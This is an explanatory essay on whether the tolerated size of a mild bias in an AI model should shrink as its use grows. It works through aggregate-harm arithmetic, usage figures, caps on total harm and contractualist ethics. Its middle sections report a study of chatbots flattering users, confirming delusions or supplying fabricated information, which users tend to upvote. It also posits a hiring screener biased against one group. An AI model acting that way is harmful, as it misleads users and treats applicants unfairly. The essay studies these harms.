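# Whether tolerance for a mild AI model tendency should shrink as deployment volume grows

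## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A mild tendency in an AI model is a lean in its outputs that is small in any one decision but goes in the same direction across many. A chatbot might describe one party's policies slightly more warmly than another's. A program that sorts job applications might turn away qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men. Nobody reading a single answer would notice, and in a tool with a few hundred users hardly anyone would care. But the most popular models answer billions of requests a day, and people disagree about whether that should change how large a lean is acceptable. The practical question is whether developers or regulators should set stricter limits for the most widely used models than for the rest.

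The lean repeats because companies run many identical copies of one model. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights, which the company loads onto thousands of machines, and each request goes to whichever machine is free. Most chatbots pick their words with some randomness, so two copies can answer the same question differently, but their answers still vary around the same lean. Because every copy has that lean, it doesn't cancel out the way individual preferences partly do among a thousand human recruiters, some of whom favor one sort of applicant and some another. A prejudice that all the recruiters share wouldn't cancel out either.

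Copies of a model have the same weights, so they lean the same way each time they get the same instructions and the same sort of case. In practice, their leanings vary somewhat, because employers give a model their own instructions and developers replace versions every few months. A lean that appears under one set of instructions can vanish or even reverse under another.

### The formula and a worked example

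Three quantities go into the basic sum. The per-decision effect is how much the tendency changes one decision, as a change in probability or in size. Volume is the number of decisions or responses a deployed model produces in a stated period. Severity is how bad one resulting harm is for the person who suffers it. When the per-decision effect is an added probability of harm, multiplying the three gives aggregate harm, the expected total:

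aggregate harm = volume × added probability of harm per decision × severity

Suppose a hypothetical company sells a CV screener, a model that reads job applications and either passes each one to a human recruiter or rejects it. The screener passes qualified members of one group 1 percentage point less often than equally qualified people outside it. Over 10,000 decisions about qualified members of that group, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01, or 100 passes. Over 100 million such decisions, it is 1 million passes. The screener is the same at both volumes, and each qualified applicant from the group faces the same extra 1-in-100 chance of rejection. In most cases, neither the applicant nor the employer could ever find out whether the tendency caused her rejection.

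The word "added" means that only the extra percentage point belongs in the sum. If the screener also wrongly rejects a fifth of all qualified applicants, whatever their group, that may be a serious fault, but it is not part of this tendency.

The total also depends on whose decisions one counts. If 10,000 employers each use the screener for 10,000 decisions about the group, each employer is responsible for about 100 lost passes and the developer for a million. An employer looking at its own records might reasonably consider the loss minor. One needs to state the period too, since any tool that runs long enough will reach any given total.

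Those figures count passes, which sets severity at one unit per lost pass. The value of a pass depends on what follows it. If one pass in twenty leads to a job offer, a million lost passes means about 50,000 lost offers. If employers hire a fixed number of people, someone outside the group gets each of those offers, so the tendency moves jobs from one group to another and barely changes how many jobs there are. Deciding whether such a transfer counts as harm at full weight requires a judgment about fairness in addition to the arithmetic.

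Correlation of harms is the degree to which errors occur together or fall on the same people, instead of independently. The formula leaves it out because it doesn't change the expected total, but it can affect the actual total and how losses are distributed. If each lost pass is an independent 1-in-100 event, 100 million decisions will produce a million losses, give or take a thousand or so. If losses come in clumps, say because the model misreads transcripts from certain colleges, the total for any one month could be far from the expected figure. A million lost passes could also mean one each for a million applicants or twenty each for 50,000. Aggregate harm is the same in both cases as long as every loss is equally severe.

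### Where the straight line may bend

The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to volume. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) distinguish two meanings of scale that lawyers conflate. They use "scale is more" for cases where more of an activity produces more of the same effect, though not necessarily in proportion, and "scale is different" for cases where it produces a new kind of effect. A few delivery robots on a sidewalk are a nuisance, for example, but enough of them change what it is like to walk in the neighborhood. Their example closest to the CV screener is racial bias that has spread to all automated systems, so that separate acts of discrimination together shut people out of entire careers, a harm that no figure for the severity of one rejection captures.

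Growth can also make each instance less harmful. McKenna and Hartzog point out that once some conduct becomes the norm, there may be more reason for technology or law to adapt to it, and they say that taking scale seriously is not always an argument for more regulation. For example, applicants might learn to write for the screener, or employers might add a second check. The straight-line total is therefore a first estimate that could be too high or too low.

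Real measurements are also hard to use because they usually give a rate of worrying outputs, not an added probability of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for their potential to leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really the user's own, or acting against the user's own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, turned up in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The paper notes that rates this low still yield meaningful absolute numbers. At 1 in 1,000, 100 million conversations would include 100,000 with that potential.

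Using that rate directly in the formula would be a mistake, because Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They could seldom see what users went on to believe or do. The rate also doesn't show what the same people would have come to believe if they had used a search engine or talked to a credulous friend instead, and the formula requires that comparison. Multiplying a single average rate by total volume hides variation as well. The rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. In conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data did not establish why.

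### How large the volumes are

The volumes are fairly well known, to within a factor of two or three. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company 1.2 billion weekly users as of late September. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that ChatGPT, the company's assistant, had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. ChatGPT's search-like queries now run at about a fifth of Google's volume. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), though a monthly count is a looser measure because it includes people who open the app only once. Even more people use Google's models through its search engine, where AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, have over 2.5 billion users, according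 to Sherwood News.

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* puts Claude at 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, perhaps a twentieth of ChatGPT's audience. A limit that tightened in proportion to the number of users would have allowed Claude a tendency about twenty times as strong as ChatGPT's. The limit would also have needed constant revision, because Claude's user base was growing by about 640 percent a year.

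Volume is a count of responses, and the number of users only approximates it. In July 2025 ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to internal figures in Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts*. It had a little over 500 million weekly users then, so each sent roughly five prompts a day. The same ratio today would give about 6 billion prompts a day. The ratio may well have changed, and not necessarily downward. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, although many new, lighter users would lower the average. Even at the 2025 rate, ChatGPT handles 100 million prompts in under an hour.

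Few of those prompts are decisions about anyone. The leading uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and a tendency can affect only responses that touch its subject. If one prompt in a thousand is relevant, 100 million relevant responses take about 40 days at the 2025 rate instead of an hour. Consumer figures also leave out traffic from other companies' software, which is how a CV screener would typically reach a large model. Rijo reports that nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute pass through Google's service for such software. At roughly 2,000 tokens per application, that is enough to read about 16 million applications a minute. One model could therefore easily make 100 million decisions, the larger of the two totals in the screener example.

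### Three questions inside "tolerance"

People who ask how much of a tendency to tolerate may be asking any of these:

- whether to deploy the model at all;
- how large a tendency to allow in a model that one does deploy;
- how much to spend on finding the tendency and reducing it.

Total harm can grow with deployment volume without changing whether a model is worth deploying. Suppose someone decides whether to deploy an AI screener by weighing its total benefit against its total harm. If each decision brings an average benefit *b* and an average harm *h*, then *N* decisions bring a benefit of *N* × *b* and a harm of *N* × *h*. The total benefit is larger whenever *b* is larger than *h*, regardless of *N*. Fixed costs aside, a screener worth using for 10,000 decisions is also worth using for 100 million.

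Spending works differently, because a developer pays for a repair once and every copy of the model then has it. If an audit and retraining that would remove the screener's tendency cost $1 million, the repair would prevent 100 lost passes over 10,000 decisions, at $10,000 each. Over 100 million decisions, it would prevent 1 million, at $1 each. American negligence law makes a similar comparison in the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 case. The formula treats failing to take a precaution as negligent when the probability of harm times the size of the loss exceeds the burden of the precaution. McKenna and Hartzog describe it as the most obvious example of courts comparing harm with the cost of prevention. If a pass is worth $500, a figure chosen only for illustration, the small deployment loses $50,000 worth of passes and the large one loses $500 million worth, so the $1 million repair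 is justified only for the large one.

None of this determines how large a tendency is acceptable. Someone could think a 1-point gap is wrong at any volume, or harmless at any volume, and still agree that the company with 100 million decisions should spend more on looking for it. The question of how much to spend is easily confused with the question of how large a tendency to accept, because spending usually shrinks the tendency. But a developer can spend a great deal, fail to get the gap below 1 point, and still have to decide whether 1 point is acceptable. Strictly, tolerance is the largest per-decision effect that a developer, regulator or critic will accept.

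### Five views

Some people would cap the total harm a model does, so their tolerance for a mild tendency has to fall as volume rises. Others look at how the model treats each person. They think the fairness of imposing an extra 1-in-100 chance of rejection on an applicant doesn't depend on how many other applicants face the same risk.

Some people weigh a model's harm against its benefit, which also grows with use, and ask whether the benefit is greater. A related view compares the model with the human decision-makers it replaces. On this view, whether the screener's 1-point gap is large or small depends on the gap in the recruiters' decisions before the screener replaced them.

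Others think volume is the wrong thing to watch. They worry about how widely errors are shared, and above all whether an applicant rejected by one employer's screener will also be rejected everywhere else she applies.

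## The case for capping total harm

People who would cap a model's total harm argue that each person's loss counts equally, however many others are harmed. A qualified applicant rejected because of the CV screener's tendency loses the same thing whether she is one of 100 such applicants or one of a million, so a million of these rejections are 10,000 times as bad as 100. If 100 a year is the most anyone should accept from one hiring tool, wider use of the tool doesn't justify accepting more.

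The argument is stronger because the developer can predict the total harm. A company that releases the screener for 100 million decisions can't know which applicants will lose out, but it can know that together they will lose about a million passes. Releasing the screener is a single decision, and the company could choose differently. Describing that decision as 100 million separate risks, each too small to worry about, leaves out the total, which is the consequence the company could best foresee.

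### The formula for a cap

Let C be the largest aggregate harm that one will accept over a stated period. Rearranging the formula for aggregate harm then gives

tolerance = C ÷ (volume × severity)

Suppose C is 100 lost passes and each lost pass counts as one unit of severity. At 10,000 decisions the tolerance is 100 ÷ 10,000, a gap of 1 percentage point. At 100 million decisions it is 0.0001 percentage points. Every tenfold rise in volume cuts the tolerance to a tenth, regardless of what prevention costs. Someone who balances harm against that cost would reduce the tolerance more slowly (on simple assumptions, in inverse proportion to the square root of volume), because they would accept more total harm when prevention is expensive.

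A fixed C is easiest to defend where some real-world limit also stays fixed as deployment grows. An appeals office that can reopen 100 rejections a year can correct every loss if C is 100, but only one in 10,000 if there are a million losses. An election margin of 20,000 votes stays the same however many people use a chatbot, so a slant too weak to change the result when a million voters consult the chatbot might change it when 50 million do. Hiring has no obvious threshold of this kind, so C has to come from a judgment about how many lost passes are too many.

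### Judging responses as policies

Some of this reasoning appears in the guidance Anthropic uses to train its assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different purposes send Claude messages. It recommends imagining 1,000 users sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. For example, if they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. The document recommends more hesitation if they ask for step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home. It also says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use the answer to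 harm others.

Elsewhere, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists the number of people a harm affects among the factors that determine how much it matters. It warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society compared with one person doing the same. It also notes that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct, which is one reason it gives for Claude to avoid drastic action on its own judgment. The web edition was still online in late November 2026, with a preface almost the same as January's.

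All this supports judging a pattern of responses as a whole, which is the cap's premise, more than it supports the cap itself. The 1,000-user exercise depends on proportions. If a billion people sent the message with the same mix of purposes, a million times as many people would be helped and a million times as many harmed, but the best response would be the same. Askell and colleagues also say that Claude may occasionally do mildly harmful things, because they don't want it to be overcautious. They would allow some tasks even if most of the people asking had bad intentions, provided that the possible harm was low or the benefit to everyone else was high. A developer using a fixed cap would have to consider how many such people there were. Only the remarks on breadth and social influence make the absolute number matter, and they don't specify a limit.

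### Counting harm in real conversations

Enforcing a cap on total harm requires a way to count it. The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues shows roughly how close researchers are to doing that for chatbots. It used 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For the risk of distorting a user's picture of reality, "mild" covers flattery or leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected, and "severe" covers confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information.

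In the sample, 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,100, had severe potential to distort reality. About 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second. Claude's own website has millions of conversations a day, according to Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), and at the same rate each million would include about 760 with severe potential to distort reality.

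These figures do not yet count actual harms. The 76,000 are potential harms, and the 300,000 describes users' condition. Many of those users would have been in crisis even without the assistant. Sharma and colleagues treat vulnerability as something that may make harm more likely, so adding the 300,000 to a total of harms would be a mistake.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had been realized, such as users who acted on a false belief or wrote that they regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They consider these rates lower bounds, since people who come to regret advice seldom return to tell the chatbot. But the rates could also overstate the harm the assistant caused. It most often risked distorting reality by agreeing with what users already believed,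 and some of them would have gone on believing it anyway. The added probability of harm could therefore be higher or lower than 0.048 percent.

Classification errors matter a lot at rates this low. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model wrongly rated just 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent of conversations rated severe. In the other direction, the screening step missed a little over a tenth of the conversations that belonged in the study. A company could therefore meet or exceed a cap on severe conversations just by changing the rating model.

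One finding favors some kind of outside limit. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A developer that relies on user ratings to detect this problem could therefore make it worse, and the harm would grow with the number of users.

### Testing for very small effects

A limit of 0.0001 point is also hard to check. Suppose an auditor gives the screener pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's group. If the screener never rejects a CV because of the group, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to be 95 percent confident that the gap is below 1 point, and about 3 million to be equally confident that it is below 0.0001 point. Testing that many might be feasible because a computer can generate the CVs, but they would have to resemble real ones.

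Measuring so small a gap stops being feasible if the screener's verdicts on borderline CVs vary from one run to the next. Suppose chance alone turns 1 percent of pairs against the group and another 1 percent in its favor. Detecting a real gap of 0.0001 percentage points would then take around 160 billion pairs, over 1,000 times the number of decisions the cap is meant to govern. Developers could still aim for a limit that low, but neither they nor a regulator would know whether they had reached it.

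*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rare, serious failures at query volumes larger than those tested. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behavior, such as help with making a dangerous chemical, even when the sampled answer is harmless. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way with the number of queries, so they could fit the trend on a small set and extend it. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

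If a dangerous type of request turns up once in 10 million queries, a developer that tests 10,000 queries has a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing it. A service that answers 100 million queries will receive it about ten times. A model can therefore pass its tests and still cause harm after release, even if the model hasn't changed. This is a good reason to require more testing before a larger launch.

The work of Jones and colleagues is a weaker reason to shrink the tolerance for a mild tendency, because it concerns the most extreme queries, whereas the screener's gap is an average that is 1 point at either volume. Their forecasts also depend on users asking the sorts of things that the testers asked. Extending a million-query test a thousandfold reaches only a billion queries, less than half of what ChatGPT handled in a day in mid-2025.

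### Adding severity

So far every lost pass has counted as one unit. To compare different tools under one cap, a regulator would need a scale of severity. *HALF* (Harm-Aware LLM Fairness, 2025), a benchmark for bias in language models, sorts applications into severe, moderate and mild tiers and weights them 3:2:1, on the grounds that bias in a decision about surgery should count for more than bias in the style of a summary.

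The formula divides the tolerance by the weight for each tier. With a cap of 300 weighted units and 100 million decisions, a tool in the mild tier may add harm in 3 decisions per million, one in the moderate tier in 1.5, and one in the severe tier in 1. Tolerance should surely fall as severity rises, but the weights differ too little for this use. They were made to score models on a benchmark, where it may be enough that a failure in medicine loses more points than one in summarizing. In a cap, they have to represent how much worse one harm is than another, and few people would consider one botched surgical decision only as bad as three slightly unfair summaries.

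The problem gets worse because volumes vary much more than severity weights do, so a cap with a narrow severity scale in practice sets limits mainly by how widely a tool is used. If a summarizing tool has 100 million uses and a surgical tool has 10,000, the formula makes the summarizer's tolerance more than 3,000 times as strict, even when each surgical harm counts triple. The surgical tool's limit would be stricter only if a surgical harm counted over 10,000 times as much as a harm from a summary.

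### Who sets C

The figure of 100 lost passes came from a small deployment, where a 1-point gap over 10,000 decisions seemed bearable. Someone who found the same gap bearable over a million decisions would set C at 10,000, and the limit at 100 million decisions would be 0.01 point instead of 0.0001. A regulator can use the formula to work out how the tolerance should change as volume grows, but the choice of C is a matter of judgment, and making C 100 times larger raises every limit by the same factor.

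A developer that sets its own C has an incentive to set it high. A regulator has less of a conflict of interest, and international banking rules offer a precedent. They make the largest banks hold extra capital, partly because their failure would do more damage. But a regulator would also have to decide whether C should be the same in a country of 5 million people as in one of 500 million. If it is the same, residents of the larger country get far stronger protection simply because more people live there. If C grows in proportion to the number of people served, and each person faces about the same number of decisions, C and volume rise together and the tolerance stays the same.

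Defenders of the cap can accept some adjustment for population, because their case is about a product that grows from serving a few members of a given society to serving most of them. But they can't accept a cap C that rises as the product grows, because it would no longer limit total harm.

### One deployment, many firms

Suppose a single firm runs the screener for 100 million decisions with a gap of 0.001 point. The firm causes 1,000 lost passes, ten times its cap. If ten firms split the work equally and their screeners have the same gap, each causes 100 lost passes and complies. Applicants are no better off, because they still lose 1,000 passes in total.

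With enough firms, a cap on each one permits almost anything:

| Firms sharing 100 million decisions | Gap allowed to each | Total lost passes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 point | 100 |
| 10 | 0.001 point | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 point | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 1 million |

The last row is the original screener with the cap applied to each employer that uses it instead of to the developer. A regulator could close that gap by counting all products built on the same model as one deployment. That wouldn't help if ten developers each trained a model and all ten had the same bias, which could realistically happen. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a comparison of over 350 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard's data. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when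 they came from different providers. Sharing wrong answers isn't the same as sharing a bias against a group of applicants, but these results suggest that changing supplier may not remove such a bias.

A cap on each firm can even increase total harm. If the large firm can't reduce its gap of 0.001 point, it can comply by giving up 90 million of its 100 million decisions. If those decisions go to 9,000 small vendors, each making 10,000 decisions with the 1-point gap its cap allows, applicants lose about 900,000 passes instead of 1,000.

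The natural reply is that the cap should cover the whole market. C would then limit the total harm from all hiring tools, however many firms supply them. A regulator would need to know every firm's volume and gap, measured the same way, and have authority over foreign suppliers and over employers that run a downloaded model on their own machines. It would also have to divide C among the firms.

Dividing the market-wide cap, C, among firms in proportion to their volume gives every firm the same tolerance: C divided by the product of the market's total volume and severity. A firm with a tenth of the decisions gets a tenth of C, and its size cancels out when that share is divided by its own volume. The tolerance still falls as society hands more decisions to AI, but this approach gives up stricter limits for the most widely used models.

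Applying the same limit to every firm would be hard on small ones. A newcomer with 10,000 decisions a year would have to meet the 0.0001-point limit, even though a gap that size would mean only one fewer applicant passing its screener per century. Exempting small firms would bring back the incentive to split. The regulator could instead let firms trade their shares of C, as some governments do with pollution permits. Large developers, which can spread the cost of a repair over more decisions, would probably reduce their gaps furthest and sell the shares they didn't need. The strictest standards would then apply where volume is highest, but firms would be selling each other permission to turn away qualified applicants because of their group.

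## The case for judging each person's treatment, whatever the numbers

People who judge a tendency by how it treats each person think a 1-point gap is as fair or unfair at 10,000 decisions as it is at 100 million, because they start from individual complaints. If firms could trade shares of a cap, for example, an applicant might learn that the screener rejected her because of her group and that the firm had bought permission to do it. She would have a complaint even if she were the only person ever treated that way, and a million similar cases wouldn't make her own treatment any worse.

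The best-developed theory of this kind is the contractualism that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons count as grounds for rejection, and people can't pool their objections, so one compares the strongest objection any single person has to a principle with the strongest objection any single person has to the alternatives. Objections can concern more than lost well-being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone can reject a racist principle because it gives weight to a distinction that shouldn't matter. An applicant whom the screener marks down for her group can object on that ground as well as to the pass she lost, and neither objection grows stronger as the developer's market share grows.

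### Jones in the transmitter room

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example. In it, a man called Jones works in a television transmitter room, where an accident has left him on the floor, suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of people watching a World Cup match.

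Jones would suffer severe pain if we left him there, while each viewer would miss only fifteen minutes if we cut the broadcast. Each viewer therefore has a far weaker objection to a principle requiring the rescue than Jones has to one that lets us leave him. Scanlon doesn't let us add up the viewers' objections, because nobody suffers the total. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's point that when two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, no one in the room is suffering twice the pain. We should therefore rescue Jones whether a million people are watching or a billion.

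Some mild tendencies resemble the viewers' loss. If a chatbot pads its answers and wastes ten seconds a day for each of 100 million users, the daily total is over 31 years, but nobody loses more than ten seconds. A contractualist would fix a fault that is dangerous to even one user before fixing the padding. But if the developer can fix the padding while burdening almost no one, it should still do so, even for a handful of users, because a small objection is enough when nobody has a larger one on the other side.

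The CV screener is different because "mild" there refers to how likely the harm is. Most applicants lose nothing, but about 1 in 100 is rejected when she would otherwise have passed, which may matter a good deal to her. Whether the transmitter room example is relevant to the screener depends on whether we consider each applicant's small risk or the losses of those who end up rejected.

Numbers also have a limited role in Scanlon's theory. Suppose five swimmers are on one rock and a single swimmer is on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. All six have the same objection to drowning. The contractualist argument for saving the five is that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of them, and tossing a coin would ignore the other four. Similarly, if two faults do equal harm to each victim and a developer has time to fix only one, the developer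 should fix the one with more victims. Volume then decides which repair comes first, but it doesn't change how large a gap is acceptable.

### Which harms are large enough to add

A rule for breaking exact ties doesn't resolve near ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a choice, based on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, between sparing one person 100 years of agony and sparing a million people the same agony for 100 years minus a day. Strict one-to-one comparison favors the one person, whose complaint is slightly stronger, but hardly anyone accepts that conclusion.

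Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes Aggregate Relevant Claims, a form of limited aggregation meant to fit both this sort of case and Jones's. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. One then adds up the relevant claims, giving stronger ones more weight, and chooses the option with the larger sum.

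Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by imagining the person with the weaker claim choosing between herself and a stranger. Morality allows her some partiality toward herself, so she may use her own resources to prevent her paraplegia instead of saving the stranger's life, but she may not do the same to prevent a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64 percent agreed with both conclusions. Another 31 percent said that neither harm could outweigh a death, and only 4 percent said that both could. Voorhoeve notes that the sample is unrepresentative, probably even of philosophers.

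The test works well at the extremes. It is much harder to say whether someone could permissibly protect her own job offer instead of a stranger's life, and many of the harms people worry about in AI fall in that middle range.

Volume can matter under limited aggregation when a mild fault occasionally has a severe effect. Voorhoeve's example is the common cold, which can develop into a life-threatening lung infection. In a large enough population, a health service can be confident that some untreated colds will become life-threatening, and those patients have relevant claims. The same reasoning applies to flattery from a chatbot, which is harmless to nearly everyone but might persuade a very few users to stop taking medicine they need. There may be no such user among 1,000, but there probably will be among 100 million, and that user's claim then counts in full.

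### The case for adding all harms

Aggregationists think that no harm is too small to add. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing harms*, considers a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches that will continue unless an innocent person dies. Norcross argues that enough of these headaches would outweigh the death. Most people find that hard to accept, but a later argument in Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, derives something close to it from two ordinary judgments:

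- It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since the risks would lead to five expected deaths.
- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they all have a moderate headache for a day.

If both are right, and "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, one death is better than five million headaches.

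An anti-aggregationist can reject either step. The first depends on adding up everybody's risks and treating them as deaths. The second is plausible because each person would accept a tiny risk of death to be rid of her own headache. Someone who judges by individual risks will reject the first step, but then has to prefer five expected deaths to one certain death. Someone who judges by the eventual victims will reject the second, but then has to give everyone a headache to avoid a risk that each of them would accept.

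Parfit's argument from repetition, in *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003), is harder to answer. It describes a community of just over a million people who can either give one person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. If they choose the year every time, until each person has had a turn, everyone gains a year. If they choose the minutes every time, everyone gains about a million minutes, or nearly two years. Always favoring the person with most at stake therefore leaves everyone about a year worse off.

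One reply is that a series of acts can be wrong even though each act is fine by itself, as when someone takes fifty doses of a painkiller in an hour. But the doses interact in the body, whereas giving Bob a year doesn't change the value of giving Jim one. The reply also seems weak for an AI model, because its developer chooses one policy for the whole series before the first decision.

A better contractualist answer is that everyone in Parfit's community is worse off under the policy of giving years, so each person has her own objection to it. Contractualists can reject the policy by adding up the effects within each life, without adding across people. For a chatbot, that means looking at how often one person uses it. At the 2025 average of about five prompts a day, a user sends roughly 1,800 a year. A one-in-a-million risk of serious harm per response then becomes a risk of about 1 in 550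 per year, which is not trivial for her. A model with a few frequent users might therefore need a stricter limit per response than one with a billion occasional users.

This answer is less useful for the screener, because its tendency disadvantages the same group every time. Parfit's gains and losses even out because people take turns receiving them.

### Horton's objections to limited aggregation

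Joe Horton, another critic, argued in 2018 that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains it with two hospital wards. In the example, five lost limbs outweigh a death, but no number of lost fingers does. One ward has a dying man and the other has a thousand people who will each lose a finger, so the dying man gets priority. Then a hundred people who will each lose a limb join the man's ward, and five people who will each lose a limb join the other.

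On some versions of limited aggregation, the five limbs now outweigh the death and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred limbs, so the resources go to the other ward. This happens even though the dying man's ward gained far more patients than the other ward did, and their claims were equally strong. Hart agrees that this result is devastating for any version that allows it.

Other versions avoid that result but give strange answers when choices are combined. They imply that the hospital, making each choice separately, should save five people's limbs instead of one life, and a thousand people's fingers instead of preventing a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if it must either save both the limbs and the fingers or save the life and prevent the paraplegia, they imply that it should do the second, which reverses both choices. Horton adds that the right choice could then depend on whether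 someone's arms were long enough to press two rescue buttons at once.

Hart thinks every version of limited aggregation has this feature and that it does no serious damage. The proposed solution, Match by Closeness, first compares each claim with those closest to it in strength. In the combined case, the hundred people facing paraplegia cancel out the five facing the loss of a limb, which leaves nothing relevant to outweigh the death. In the button case, Hart says the relevant question is whether one choice restricts the other, which doesn't depend on the length of a person's arms.

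The reply seems to save the theory, but a regulator would have trouble using it, because the acceptable size of one tendency would depend on what else was in the same release. A developer that repaired two faults in separate updates could face different priorities from one that had to choose between two complete versions of its model.

Horton has also argued that limited aggregation has unacceptable implications in cases with risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, finds that the same problem arises without risk. Wu attributes the problem to the principles about choices over time that Horton relies on, and argues that they conflict with other common intuitions, including those about when people may favor themselves. The dispute matters here because a deployed model makes long series of decisions, usually with some risk in each.

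### A one-in-a-million risk for 100 million people

Suppose using an AI health assistant for a year adds a one-in-a-million risk of death. If 100 million people use it for a year, about 100 will die as a result. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the assistant by the risk to each user or by the deaths.

Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. The main defense of this approach is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk: How to count the numbers without aggregating* (2015). Rüger describes Frick's central example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die.

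Frick considers one child at a time. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to the child and the risky one 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about her would choose the risky vaccine. The calculation is the same for every other child, however many there are, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for her given what we knew.

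For the health assistant, this means dividing the weight of each user's complaint about dying by a million. If the assistant's advice is worth more to her than a one-in-a-million risk of death, she can accept that risk, and so can every other user, whether there are 10,000 of them or 100 million. But this justification depends on her getting the benefit. A job applicant gains nothing from a slight bias against her group, so an employer can't tell her that the bias was in her interest.

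Ex post contractualists look at what happens to people in the end. Somebody will almost certainly die from the risky vaccine, and death is a stronger complaint than a paralyzed leg, so they choose the safe vaccine. Where harm is uncertain, Steuwer suggests that they discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that nobody is harmed. That makes volume matter, as these figures for the health assistant show:

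| Users | Each user's added risk of death | Expected deaths | Chance that at least one user dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 1 in a million | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 100 | almost 100% |

The worst-off user's complaint grows quickly up to a few million users and then hardly changes. With 100 million users, a regulator who wanted to keep the chance of any death at 1 percent would have to reduce the risk per user to 1 in 10 billion. That limit is inversely proportional to the number of users, as it is under a cap on total harm, even though the regulator never added one person's complaint to another's.

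### Where each approach runs into trouble

The ex post approach is very hard to follow. Almost anything that 100 million people use, including a map or a recipe website, will contribute to somebody's death, and few users gain anything from it as valuable as a life. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists' principles either are aggregation under another name or would rule out all action when applied to ordinary risky conduct. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but, according to Rüger, has since changed his position and credits Frick's work.

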